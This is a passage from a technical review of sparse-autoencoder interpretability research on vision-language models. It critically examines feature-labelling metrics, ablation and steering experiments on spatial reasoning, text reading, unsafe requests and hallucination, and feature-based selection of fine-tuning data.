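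Kravets and colleagues take the text feature that activates most strongly on an image patch and look it up on Neuronpedia, a public website with labels for many text-trained dictionaries, so they don't need an explainer.

### Masks, heatmaps and blank images

As Lanza and colleagues point out, masking loses information, but keeping the context also has a drawback. Ferrando and colleagues trained dictionaries on the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3 and compared two ways of showing an explainer a feature's top five images. One blacks out the inactive patches, and the other overlays a heatmap of the activation on the whole image.

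With whole pictures, the explainer often labelled the wrong thing. One feature responded to branches but was labelled "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", because birds often appeared in its top images. Ferrando and colleagues call this contextual bias, and measured it on the 300 features where two labelling methods differed most in IoU. With heatmaps, the explainer described an animal instead of the background for 42% of these features in InternVL3 and a similar or slightly higher share in Gemma 3 (the published count and percentage disagree). With masks, it did so for 6% in InternVL3 and 8% in Gemma 3. The rates would be lower in a random sample, because these features were chosen for their disagreement.

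Heatmaps did better on another test. Ferrando and colleagues had an image generator draw pictures from each label and measured the chance that a generated picture activated the feature more than a random photo did. In Gemma 3, that chance was 0.79 with heatmaps and 0.72 with masks, while the two were nearly equal in InternVL3. So neither format is better in general. If they produce different labels for a feature, someone should look at the pictures.

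The same group also had each VLM label features of its own image encoder. They gave it a white image, added one feature's decoder direction at every position in the encoder, and prompted it for a description. For the feature above, the label was a dense cluster of thin branches with small berries. Because this method uses no example images, the label can't include a bird that happens to be in all of them. Used alone, the method scored lower on the generated pictures, at 0.68 for Gemma 3 and 0.66 for InternVL3, but labels from example images were better when they resembled the label from the white image. Combining the example images with the added direction gave the best scores, from 0.79 to 0.84.

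Almost none of this shows up in the IoU scores. In Gemma 3, with masks, the three methods scored 0.211, 0.211 and 0.216 on images that the explainer had not seen. Ferrando and colleagues used IoU as a filter and discarded features whose best label scored below 0.2. The average in LLaVA-NeXT is also 0.2, though the two numbers come from different models and kinds of dictionary.

### How automatic labels go wrong

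The main failures leave different traces:

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The label fits the five examples by coincidence | It fails on new images, or a second set of examples gives an unrelated label |
| The label ignores weak activations | It predicts the strongest examples but not those from the middle and bottom of the range |
| The explainer and the scorer share a blind spot | People, or a different model, reject labels that the scorer accepts |
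| Masking removed the context | The label changes when the explainer sees the whole picture |
| The label is too broad | New text or images made from the label don't activate the feature |

Weak activations matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a feature fires at strength 10 on 50 patches with stop signs and at strength 1 on 5,000 patches with other red things, such as cars. The five images that activate it most strongly all show stop signs, but the other red things account for 99% of the patches and 91% of the total activation. A researcher who removes this feature to study stop signs would also change how the model represents red cars.

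Blind spots that the models share are harder to find, because every automatic score looks fine. LLaVA's image encoder is a CLIP model, and Zhang and colleagues scored the labels with another CLIP model. If CLIP represents a distinction poorly, such as left versus right, a label that describes it correctly is unlikely to score higher.

IoU has a related problem in the language layers, because features often fire outside the object they detect, as in the box test by Kravets and colleagues. For example, a cat feature might fire on the carpet next to the cat. After masking, the explainer receives only the carpet and outputs the label "carpet". The segmentation model then outlines the carpet, the overlap is large, and the wrong label gets a high score. The correct label, "cat", would score close to zero.

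Some feature labels on Neuronpedia are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a text feature labelled as web development instructions. Passages written from that label didn't activate the feature, because it responds to code in one programming language, Dart. *FADE* (2025), which scores how well descriptions fit text features, found that they fit less well in larger dictionaries. One explanation it offers is that a larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, so a slightly inaccurate description misses the feature. If so, the large size of Zhang and colleagues' dictionary probably made accurate labelling harder.

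Some features respond to several unrelated things, so a single phrase can't describe them. Lanza and colleagues instruct the explainer to write only one concept for each set of examples. *SAGE* (2025) proposes an agent for text features that writes several possible explanations, tests each on the model and revises them.

### Stricter tests, and how stable the scores are

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a labelling method for text features that addresses several of these failures. The explainer receives up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. A second model then uses only the label to predict the feature's activations in separate articles. The test includes up to 50 passages where the feature fires, drawn from the whole activation range, and 50 random ones where it doesn't. A harder version uses passages where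 the feature doesn't fire but another feature with a similar decoder direction does. Two models from different developers, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each write labels and test the other's.

The same design would work for image features. The hard cases for "train tracks" could be photos of ladders, fences or roads, found by searching for images that activate the nearest features in the dictionary.

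Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use pairs of synthetic images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. A feature for striped bellies should activate on the second image but not the first. They matched features to human annotations rather than to written labels, using dictionaries on CLIP and DINOv2. Of the measures they evaluated, only their own reliably distinguished trained dictionaries from untrained ones with random weights. One could apply a similar control to LLaVA by running the whole labelling pipeline on an untrained dictionary and measuring its IoU and CLIP scores. If the five top images for an untrained feature also look alike, which is quite possible because similar patches have similar activations, part of the 0.20 does not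 reflect what the dictionary learned.

Even a good test can give unstable results for individual features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored labels for text features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the label, as well as the type of sparse autoencoder. On every score, the first four choices together accounted for more of the variation than the type of autoencoder. For one score on Pythia, redrawing the examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%.

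The mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, but the ten features that scored best on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Even so, detection was the most stable of the four scores. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, even rewording the label.

By that standard, the 0.03 difference in detection score between Lanza and colleagues' labels and those for Llama 3.1 8B is too small to interpret, and their fuzzing scores provide little information. The scores for image labels have not been tested in a comparable way, and with five examples per feature there is no reason to expect them to be steadier. Picking the ten features with the highest IoU for an experiment may therefore be close to picking at random among the decent ones. It is safer to split the image collection in half, label each candidate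 feature once from each half, and keep the features whose two labels agree.

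## Testing features by removing and steering them

A label such as "train tracks" describes the patches on which a feature fires. It doesn't show that the VLM uses the feature when it writes an answer, because later layers may not use the feature's direction. The zeroing experiment by Rajaram and colleagues suggests that this happens often on image tokens after the early layers.

Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature while the model runs and comparing the outputs. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 features with object labels from their layer-25 dictionary. They gave LLaVA-NeXT-8B a plain white picture, asked what was in it, and steered one feature at a time. Only 11 features changed the answer. For selected cases, GPT-4o rated the relevance of the steered answers at 6.4 out of 10, compared with 2.0 for a random selection.

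The other 89 features may still matter. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result depends on the prompt and that other features can suppress the effect. For example, a "wheel" feature might change an answer about a street but not one about a blank page.

### Clamping, projecting out and adding

Clamping sets a feature's activation to a chosen value $c$ and leaves the other activations alone. Because feature $j$ contributes $f_j(x)\,d_j$ to the reconstruction, clamping moves the residual-stream vector to

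$$x' = x + (c - f_j(x))\,d_j$$

Setting $c = 0$ ablates the feature by removing its contribution, while a large $c$ steers the model towards whatever the feature represents.

Zhang and colleagues instead splice in the steered reconstruction, so the proper comparison is the model with an unsteered reconstruction, not the original model. They also clamp before the TopK step. Setting a feature to zero therefore lets in the 257th strongest feature, and a feature clamped to a small value can drop out.

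Projecting out a direction removes everything that lies along it, whichever feature put it there. For a decoder direction of length 1, the formula is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d_j)\,d_j$$

Steering by adding a direction, $x' = x + \alpha d$, does not require a dictionary. The direction $d$ is usually a difference of means, the average activation on inputs that have some property minus the average on inputs that lack it. This method is also called contrastive activation addition (CAA) and is the simple baseline that a dictionary feature has to outperform.

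The toy dictionary's first patch, where the dog feature has an activation of 2.0, shows how the operations differ.

| Operation | New activation | Dot product with the dog direction | Grass feature afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0) | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Clamp dog to 0 | (1.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Project out the dog direction | (0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Add 4 times the dog direction | (7.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0) | 7.0 | 3.9 |

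Clamping the dog feature leaves some of the dog direction in place because the grass feature overlaps with it. Projecting out the dog direction removes the remainder too, but damages the grass feature more. Every operation on the dog feature changes the grass feature, so an experiment needs a second measurement on a task that the dog feature shouldn't affect.

### One gradient for all the features

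Measuring the effect of removing one feature at one token takes a full run of the model. A single image gives LLaVA-NeXT-8B 147,456 feature-token pairs to test, even without the enlarged tiles. Zhang and colleagues use a gradient to estimate all of these effects at once.

Let $m$ be the model's preference for the answer it gave over an alternative, such as the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Let $g$ be the gradient of $m$ with respect to the residual stream at one token. Removing feature $j$ there moves the activation by $-f_j(x)\,d_j$, so

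$$\Delta m \approx -f_j(x)\,(d_j \cdot g)$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give $g$ at every token, and computing the scores then takes only dot products. If the dog feature has an activation of 2.0 and $d_j \cdot g$ is 0.3, removing the feature lowers the preference for "yes" by an estimated 0.6.

The estimate holds for small changes, but removing a strongly active feature is a large change. Suppose $m$ rises by 3 for each unit of the dog feature until the activation reaches 0.5, and then stays flat. At an activation of 2.0, the gradient is zero, so the feature gets a score of zero, but removing it would lower $m$ by 1.5. Gradient scores are best used to choose which features to test by actually removing them.

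Batra and colleagues apply the same shortcut in the opposite direction, to find which attention heads produce a feature. They run the model once on the original image and once with every input image token replaced by an average image token from 256 VQAv2 samples. Then they estimate how much each head's change between the two runs affects the feature's direction at the text tokens. For spatial features, these scores peaked in the middle layers of LLaVA-MORE. One head in layer 13 recurred across features, and in example images it attended to the relevant objects for questions about one thing being "on top of" another. The scores use absolute values, so a head that suppresses a feature can rank as high as one that produces it.

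### Emotions, a chairman and a map

Zhang and colleagues present their steering results mostly as case studies. To find an emotion feature, they took a picture that shows the emotion, listed between 30 and 100 of its most active features, and picked candidates by hand. The list has to be long because features for colours, shapes and textures rank highest. In a picture of a joyful scene, the "happy" feature ranked only 78th.

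When asked about its feelings, the unmodified model answered that it had none. Clamping the "happy" feature to a high value made it express happiness, and a "sad" feature likewise made it express sadness. Another feature fired on pictures of people eating and on the word "hungry" inside a picture. When this feature was clamped to 50, the model responded to a request for a story about Alice and Bob with one about a greedy man who wanted as much money as possible.

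These cases show that features found through pictures can change text on other subjects. They don't show how often this works, because the group steered the 5,000 features it had examined and kept interesting examples. Some of the examples are also evidence against the labels. A feature that fires on chairs produced a story about a chairman, and one that fires on keys and keychains produced a story about developing analytics software. Both effects make more sense if each direction is connected to the word "chair" or "key" than if it stands only for the object.

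The longest case study traces a mistake LLaVA made on a picture from the hallucination benchmark HallusionBench. The picture is a map that doesn't show Bolivia, but LLaVA answered "yes" to a question about Bolivia and the Amazon Basin. Zhang and colleagues used the gradient scores to find what favoured "yes" over "no". Among the image tokens, the top ten features pointed to the map's legend and country names, so the model was using the relevant parts of the picture. Among the text tokens, "Bolivia" contributed most. The group concludes that the question led the model to answer from general knowledge instead of from the map.

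To correct the answer, they clamped features that respond to text in pictures. When they clamped a feature that fires on the word "Barcelona" on street signs, the model answered that the map doesn't show Bolivia in its entirety. When they clamped one that fires on "Los" on traffic signs, it answered that the map doesn't indicate whether Bolivia covers part of the basin, then went on to what "is known" about Bolivia. Both answers are more cautious than "yes", but neither makes clear that Bolivia is missing.

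The clamped features were also not the ones the trace had identified. Pushing any feature to an extreme value may disturb the model enough to change a borderline answer, and a control with random features would show how often that happens. The group's follow-up on 100 HallusionBench examples does not settle the question. Clamping a single feature improved 9 answers, worsened 2 and left 89 the same. If a changed answer were equally likely to be better or worse, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time.

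Lanza and colleagues clamped one visual, one textual and one multimodal feature from the same dictionary to 60, nearly 20 times the average activation, and asked the model for a story about a person. The multimodal feature changed the story most, and the changes were generally larger when the prompt included a picture. Because they tested only one feature of each kind, the differences between kinds may come from the particular features chosen.

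### Twenty features for one ImageNet class

Rajaram and colleagues first tested steering vectors that don't require a dictionary. For each of 50 random pairs of ImageNet classes, they averaged each class's activations over all image tokens of many pictures, subtracted one average from the other, and added the difference to every image token of a new picture. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for coherence and for how far they had shifted towards the target class, and its scores agreed well with crowd workers' judgements. The effect grew with steering strength. In one example, the description changed from two lions to two people in lion costumes, and then to two people wearing backpacks.

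The group then asked how well the dictionary could express these vectors. For a steering vector $v$, they searched for coefficients $a_i$ that minimise

$$1 - \cos\!\Big(v,\ \sum_i a_i d_i\Big) + \lambda\, R(a)$$

where $R(a)$ estimates the share of coefficients that aren't zero. Fewer than 100 features were enough for a close match, far fewer than random vectors needed, and individual neurons made a worse dictionary. In the steering test, combinations of about 20 features performed comparably to the original vectors. The features with positive coefficients fired on pictures of the target class, and those with negative coefficients fired on pictures of the original class.

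Chance can't easily explain this. If 32,000 decoder directions were spread at random over 4,096 dimensions, the best 20 together would reach a cosine of only about 0.25 with an arbitrary vector. The dictionary has therefore learned directions that the model responds to. But a class corresponds to a group of features, so clamping a single "pizza" feature might do much less than the full vector. And because the search started from a vector that already worked, it doesn't show that picking 20 features by their labels would have the same effect.

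Rajaram and colleagues tried two kinds of directions taken from text in the same test. One is the difference between the vectors that the model uses at its output to score the two class names. The other is the difference between the activations at the layer to be steered when the class names are run through the language model. At the image tokens, neither worked better than random vectors.

If LLaVA-NeXT represented a pictured pizza and the word "pizza" along the same direction in these layers, the word's direction should have steered the image tokens. Rajaram and colleagues attribute the failure to depth, because text-like features appear on image tokens in later layers, where the model no longer uses those tokens for captioning. The output vectors were weak candidates because they belong to the last layer. A bare class name also provides little information for finding a direction, and averaging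 over many sentences about pizza would be a fairer test.

### Removing spatial features

Batra and colleagues tested many more individual features and included controls. For spatial reasoning, they started with the features that, by their rule, multimodal training had altered. They compared each feature's per-token firing rate on VQAv2 questions containing words like "left" or "behind" with its rate on VQAv2 in general. They kept a feature if its odds of firing were at least three times as high on the spatial questions and its firing rate was at least 5 percentage points higher.

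As a further filter, the group replaced the question with neutral prompts such as "Describe how the items are arranged" and dropped the features that stopped activating, since these had been responding to the question's wording. This left 711 features in LLaVA-MORE and about 1,400 in PaliGemma 2.

To remove a feature, they projected its direction out of the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer, but only at text tokens. No layer could then write the direction back. This does more than remove one feature, because the dictionary gives the direction's meaning only at layer 9, and the same direction may carry something else at layer 20. A drop in accuracy therefore shows only that the model needs the direction somewhere in its text processing.

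The test was the spatial dataset VSR, in a yes/no format. The table gives changes in percentage points for the top features of each model, removed one at a time:

| Model | Features | Mean change on VSR | Range | Largest change on general questions (VQAv2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | 10 | −10.1 | −6.4 to −15.5 | −0.8 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 10 | −12.3 | −6.9 to −30.6 | −1.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 8 | −14.6 | −12.3 to −17.1 | −1.5 |

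As a further control, the group removed the same features on VSR statements with relations such as "wears" or "made of". Accuracy changed by at most 2.7 points in LLaVA-MORE and PaliGemma 2. Removing ten randomly chosen features from the same layers of PaliGemma 2 lowered spatial accuracy by 0.5 points on average and never changed it by more than 2. The large drops therefore come from the directions the group selected rather than from projection itself.

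The size of the drops needs more caution. The group scored each feature on a subset of VSR built from the samples that activate it most. This is a reasonable test of whether the model uses a feature when it fires, but it doesn't show that accuracy on VSR as a whole falls by 10 to 15 points. The subsets can also be small. For "ahead of", removal lowered accuracy by 10.26 points and the gain from better steering was 15.4 points. These figures match 4 and 6 answers out of 39, or the same fractions of a multiple of 39. If the ten features had the largest effects among hundreds tested, some of their measured effect is luck that wouldn't recur on new questions.

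Batra and colleagues also removed the ten PaliGemma 2 features from the model's pretrained version, which lacks the final instruction tuning. The average drop was 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 in the tuned model, though the drop for "ahead of" was identical in both. They conclude that these spatial abilities come mostly from multimodal training. But the pretrained version already takes images, so the comparison isolates the last stage of training and doesn't test the base language model. They also chose the features for their effect in the tuned model, which makes a smaller effect elsewhere likely.

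### Why firing rates alone are a bad guide

The most useful control varies the selection rule and keeps the dictionary and the removal method fixed:

| How the features were chosen (PaliGemma 2) | Change on VSR | Change on VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fire more on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| … and are active on runs with images | −15.9 | −26.3 |
| … and keep firing on neutral prompts (no image criterion) | −14.6 | −24.4 |
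| Fire more on spatial questions and altered by multimodal training | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All criteria together | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Removing features chosen by firing rate hurts spatial accuracy, but it also lowers accuracy on general questions by about 25 points. The whole model depends on these features. An experimenter who measured only VSR would have mistaken them for excellent spatial features.

In the table, features chosen by the rule about altered features have almost no effect without the neutral-prompt filter and a strong effect with it, although the filter only discards candidates. One possible reason is that the group ranked features differently for different rows. The −12.3 in the last row equals the average for the ten features in the main results, which are listed there in order of effect. If the group chose those ten by effect and the ten in the other rows by firing odds, the last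 row had an advantage.

### The dictionary trained from scratch

Batra and colleagues ran the same removal test on a LLaVA-MORE dictionary trained from random weights, using the ten spatial features that ranked highest by firing odds. The average change on VSR was +0.22 points, compared with −10.11 for the features from the warm-started dictionary. They conclude that ordinary training on VLM activations doesn't recover the causally effective features.

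The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the selection broke down before the removal began. The odds ratio for a feature is

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{\text{fires on target} \times \text{silent on baseline}}{\text{fires on baseline} \times \text{silent on target}}$$

where each entry is a count. If a feature is never silent on the target data, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Suppose feature A fires on every spatial token and on 90% of ordinary ones, while feature B fires on 60% of spatial tokens and on 5% of ordinary ones. B is obviously the better candidate, with a ratio of 28.5, but A ranks above it.

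The ten removed features all came from layer 5 and fired on every VSR sample. They belonged to a larger group with tied scores, so choosing these ten over the others was arbitrary. The warm-started features came from layers 7 to 18. The result shows that removing ten nearly always-active features from one early layer does little.

Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, found a similar pattern in the image encoder. Zeroing always-active features left LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the object-hallucination test POPE at 84.7%, while zeroing image-specific features cut it to 63.1%.

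Other evidence also points against the conclusion. Rajaram and colleagues trained their dictionaries from random weights, and 20 of the resulting features were enough to change what LLaVA-NeXT described. But their training set was 50 times as large, so the small scratch dictionary on LLaVA-MORE might still lack good spatial features. A direct test would be to find the closest direction in the scratch dictionary to each of the ten effective directions in the warm-started dictionary, and remove that one instead.

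### Unsafe requests and text in pictures

Batra and colleagues tested safety on VLSBench, whose harmful requests look harmless without the picture. Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged whether PaliGemma 2 complied with each request. Removing the top "unsafe" feature for each of six categories reduced harmful compliance by 18 to 28 points, most for self-harm and least for illegal activity, while accuracy on general questions changed by at most 1 point. The average drop over all 1,061 candidate features was 9.7 points.

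Some of these removals made the model's output collapse instead of producing a refusal, and the group has to filter such features out afterwards. This affects the whole measurement, because a nonsensical answer doesn't comply with a harmful request and so counts as an improvement. The controls would probably not reveal the problem. One measures general accuracy with yes/no questions, which a model may still answer when it can no longer write a paragraph. The other uses 100 harmless requests, to which the model almost never gave unsafe answers before the removals, so it can detect only new unsafe answers. Reporting the share of fluent refusals among the answers that changed would show how much of the 18 to 28 point improvement is real.

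The results for reading text in pictures resemble the spatial ones. Removing five features lowered accuracy on their categories of OCRBench, a test of text recognition, by 10 to 28 points, with an average of 16.9. Accuracy on general questions fell by at most 1.6 points.

### Steering with a plain average

Batra and colleagues steered the pretrained PaliGemma 2 towards correct spatial answers, using directions from the instruction-tuned version. Their method, MMDiff-CAA, adds difference-of-means vectors at several layers and a feature's decoder direction at the feature's own layer. It beat a single difference-of-means vector by 3.6 points on average. The group also tested the ingredients separately on the same ten spatial features:

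| What they added to the activations | Change on VSR |
|---|---|
| One feature's decoder direction | +2.6 |
| All ten decoder directions | +3.7 |
| Difference of means at one layer | +9.0 |
| Difference of means at several layers | +10.8 |
| Difference of means at several layers, plus one decoder direction | +12.6 |

The dictionary features alone did much worse than the plain average. However, using the dictionary to choose the layers at which to add the averages gained 1.8 points, and adding the decoder direction gained another 1.8. The group could add this direction at three strengths, so if they chose the best one on the test questions, part of the second gain comes from tuning.

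Much of the advantage comes from a few features. "Ahead of" accounts for 15.4 of the 36 points gained across the ten features, and the other nine gained about 2.3 points on average. For text in pictures, MMDiff-CAA gained an average of 1.8 points over the single vector across five features, but one feature gained 7.7 points and the other four averaged 0.3.

### Steering against made-up objects

VLMs often mention objects that aren't in the picture. Hua, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, tried to reduce this with the layer-25 dictionary that Zhang and colleagues had published for LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They had the model caption 4,000 COCO pictures and saved its activations whenever it wrote the name of an object. They then sorted the activations by whether the object was real or invented and balanced the two groups, which left 1,784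 activations.

For each of the 131,072 features, they computed how much more often it fired on invented objects than on real ones. The feature with the largest difference became the "hallucination" direction, and the one with the most negative difference became the "faithful" direction. On the held-out tenth of the data, the hallucination feature's activation had a rank correlation of 0.42 with whether the object was invented. This correlation is modest and could have an indirect cause. If invented objects tend to come late in a caption, a feature that tracks position in the caption would show a similar correlation.

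While the model writes, Hua and colleagues add the faithful direction at the image tokens and subtract the hallucination direction at the tokens already written. They scale each change to the length of the activation it applies to:

$$\alpha = \gamma\,\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

A fixed strength would be too weak on some tokens and too strong on others. They scored captions of 500 COCO pictures with CHAIR, which measures the share of captions that mention at least one absent object:

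| Model | Ordinary decoding | Best alternative decoding method | With dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 29.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4% | 44.0% | 41.1% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 45.4% | 45.9% | 38.5% |

Shorter captions would lower this score by mentioning fewer objects, but the captions stayed about the same length in the two LLaVA models and got longer in InstructBLIP. On LLaVA-NeXT, the 2-point advantage over the best alternative is about as large as the variation between random seeds (1.2 to 1.5 points).

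The success on the other two models is hard to reconcile with the explanation. The dictionary comes from a VLM built on Llama 3, while LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP use Vicuna, so a "faithful" direction from one should be close to a random direction in the other. Yet the two Vicuna-based models gained 8.4 and 6.9 points, more than the 4.4 gained by the model the directions came from. Steering along almost any direction at the right strength might make captions more cautious. Repeating the experiment with random directions would test this.

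The part of the method that acts on the image tokens may also contribute little. If the intervention is at layer 25, where the directions come from, the model may hardly use the image tokens by then. Testing the two parts separately would show which one reduces hallucination.

Methods that don't use a sparse autoencoder are strong baselines. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares several on POPE. In one setting, LLaVA-1.5 alone answered 81.4% of questions correctly. VTI and ICT, which shift the model's activations, raised this to 86.5% and 87.4%, while VCD, which changes only how the model picks its words, reached 84.3%. Hua and colleagues' CHAIR comparison includes VCD but neither VTI nor ICT, so it doesn't show whether sparse autoencoder directions work better than simpler steering.

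Results can also depend on steering strength. *Revis* (2026), another method that steers hidden activations to reduce hallucination, reports results at six strengths. Accuracy on POPE rose from 88.2% to a peak of 90.1% at the second-highest strength. The score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, was 70.2 without steering, 73.1 at the lowest strength, which was its best, and 69.5 at the second-highest. The share of captions with an invented object went from 31% to 27%, 26%, 29%, 25%, 30% and 29% as the strength increased. These are all whole percentages, which is consistent with a test on 100 captions. The standard error would then be about 4.5 points, so most of the movement could be noise, and picking the strength with the lowest rate would make a method look better than it is.

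Hua and colleagues could make the missing comparison with little extra work, using the data they already have. Subtracting their average activation for real objects from their average for invented ones gives a difference-of-means vector for hallucination. Steering with this vector at the same tokens, with the strength chosen on separate pictures, would show what the dictionary adds.

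## Using features to select training data

Fine-tuning a VLM on every available sample takes a lot of compute, and some samples may be useless or misleading. Lou and colleagues use their dictionaries to choose training samples, each a picture with its text. They score each sample by the features it activates, giving more weight to features that look alike in images and text. They claim that a VLM can reach more than 110% of its full-data performance with under half of the data.

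### Ranking a dataset in three stages

1. **Collect tokens.** They run the VLM and the dictionary on 1,000 samples from the dataset. For each feature, they record every token where its activation is above 1.
2. **Weight the features.** For each feature, they compute the cross-modal weight (the average cosine between its paired text and image activations) from the five strongest tokens of each kind.
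3. **Score the samples.** They then run the whole dataset through the VLM. A sample's score is the sum of the weights of all features that exceed 1 on at least one of its tokens.

They sort the dataset by this score and train on the top 20%, for example.

Suppose a dictionary had four features with weights of 0.7 for dog, 0.6 for ball, 0.4 for brick and 0.4 for handwriting. The ranking of three invented samples would be:

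| Sample | Active features | Number active | Sum of weights | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog by a brick wall with a handwritten sign, captioned "a cat" | dog, brick, handwriting | 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| A dog with a ball, captioned "a dog with a ball" | dog, ball | 2 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| A bare brick wall, captioned "a brick wall" | brick | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The sample with the wrong caption ranks first because it activates the most features. The dog feature contributes its full weight to this sample even though it fires only on the picture, because the weight reflects how the feature behaved across the 1,000 samples, not whether this picture and caption match.

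Lou and colleagues also tried two simpler rankings. The first counts all active features, and it also puts the wrongly captioned sample first. The second counts only co-occurring features, which fire on both image and text tokens of a sample. It would give the three samples scores of 0, 2 and 1, and would therefore put the wrongly captioned sample last.

With a real dictionary, the weighted sum may differ little from the plain count. Suppose the weights average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a sample activates 400 features. If those features were a random draw, the sample's average weight would typically vary by only $0.1/\sqrt{400} = 0.005$, or less than 2%. A sample with 20% more active features would then almost always score higher. Real samples don't activate features at random, so their averages vary more than this, but long answers and crowded pictures still tend to score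 higher because they activate more features.

### Keeping a quarter of the patches

Before selecting training data, Lou and colleagues used similar scores in their ImageNet patch test. They gave the model a fixed prompt and kept only the highest-scoring 75%, 50% or 25% of each photo's patches. Besides the three scores above, they tried the total activation on each patch.

With 75% or 50% of the patches, all four scores kept accuracy close to that of the full photo. With 25%, the total activation, the plain count and the cross-modal score kept accuracy near 70%. The co-occurring count did worse, and random patches did worst. The plot covers accuracies from 50% to 90%, so the advantage over random patches is probably at most about 20 points.

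This test gives slight evidence that the weights help. The cross-modal score and the co-occurring count use the same features, those that fire on both the prompt and the picture, and differ only in the weights. The cross-modal score did better than the co-occurring count, but only about as well as the plain count.

The task may also be easy for any score that ranks detailed patches highly. In the example photo of a dog, the method dropped patches from the edges inwards until almost only the dog remained. ImageNet photos usually have their subject near the middle, so keeping a central square with a quarter of the patches would be a better baseline than keeping random patches.

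### Fine-tuning on the selected samples

For the main experiment, Lou and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training sample contains a better and a worse answer to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to give the better one. They used 40,000 image-and-text samples from Align-Anything, a preference dataset, and trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Chameleon-7B for three epochs on either the top-ranked part of the data or a random part of the same size.

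They tested the models on LLaVA-Bench, a small set of open-ended questions about pictures that Liu and colleagues made for the first LLaVA. GPT-4 grades each answer relative to a reference answer, so a score can exceed 100. Because LLaVA-NeXT was already too strong to benefit from most datasets, they used only Chameleon for a second dataset, RLAIF-V. The last column below divides each score by its published percentage:

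| Model and dataset | Ranking | Data kept | Score | Relative to full data | Implied full-data score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, Align-Anything | co-occurring count | 50% | 108.17 | 115% | 94.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Align-Anything | cross-modal score | 20% | 104.20 | 108% | 96.5 |
| Chameleon, Align-Anything | cross-modal score | 70% | 52.13 | 120% | 43.4 |
| Chameleon, RLAIF-V | cross-modal score | 10% | 54.23 | 125% | 43.4 |

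Only the last row strictly matches the claim of more than 110% of the performance with less than 50% of the data. The first row comes close, with exactly half of the data. The second falls short on performance, and the third uses too much data. In a lay summary, Lou and colleagues say that the best quarter of the data beat the whole dataset, which fits these results better.

The implied full-data scores are also odd. The first two rows should have the same score, because the ranking makes no difference when the model trains on everything, but they differ by 2.4 points, which is too much for rounding to explain. The gap could come from separate training runs, in which case chance alone moves scores by a couple of points. For Chameleon, two different datasets imply the same full-data score, so both percentages may refer to a single reference run.

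The full dataset isn't the best baseline because every run lasted three epochs, so a model trained on 20% of the data also received only a fifth as many updates. LLaVA-NeXT's scores fell as the share of data grew past a moderate level. Lou and colleagues attribute this to low-quality samples, but the cause could also be too much training on a model that was already good. If so, a random fifth of the data might also beat the full dataset.

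Comparing each selected subset with a random subset of the same size avoids this problem. On LLaVA-NeXT, the cross-modal ranking beat random selection at every size. On Chameleon with Align-Anything, the rankings did about as well as random selection at small sizes, and the gap was largest between 50% and 70% of the data. These results favour the method, but Lou and colleagues show the random scores only as curves and don't report repeated runs. Each published peak is also the best score from several rankings and sizes, so it probably includes some luck.

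### Cross-modal features or rich samples?

If the gain comes from features that link images and text, the cross-modal score should clearly beat the plain count. In their fine-tuning experiments, Lou and colleagues compared the two only on LLaVA-NeXT. The plain count generally beat random selection, the cross-modal score was the most stable, and the co-occurring count had the highest peak. The plots for Chameleon leave out the plain count, so the experiments on a second model and a second dataset can't help answer this question.

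A comparison with instruction-following difficulty (IFD), an older method that uses no dictionary, gives further reason for doubt. IFD scores a text sample by how much the instruction helps a model predict the answer. Lou and colleagues adapted it to image data and found that it performed about as well as their cross-modal score, with a slightly higher peak. They argue that IFD needs an extra model and their method doesn't, but theirs needs a trained dictionary, so it has this advantage only for someone who already has one.

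They also report a correlation of 0.84 between the fine-tuned models' LLaVA-Bench scores and the average cross-modal weight of their features. This could mean that better alignment between images and text improves a model, or that both measures change with the amount of training data, which differed between the models.

The scoring rule doesn't measure the difference between the better and the worse answer, which is what DPO learns from. A detailed photo with two nearly identical answers would score highly but teach the model little.

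Work on text-only models suggests that response length could explain part of the gain. Picking the samples with the longest responses works surprisingly well for choosing instruction data, and Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the features those samples contain, in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*. Their method adds samples with features that the selected set doesn't have yet.

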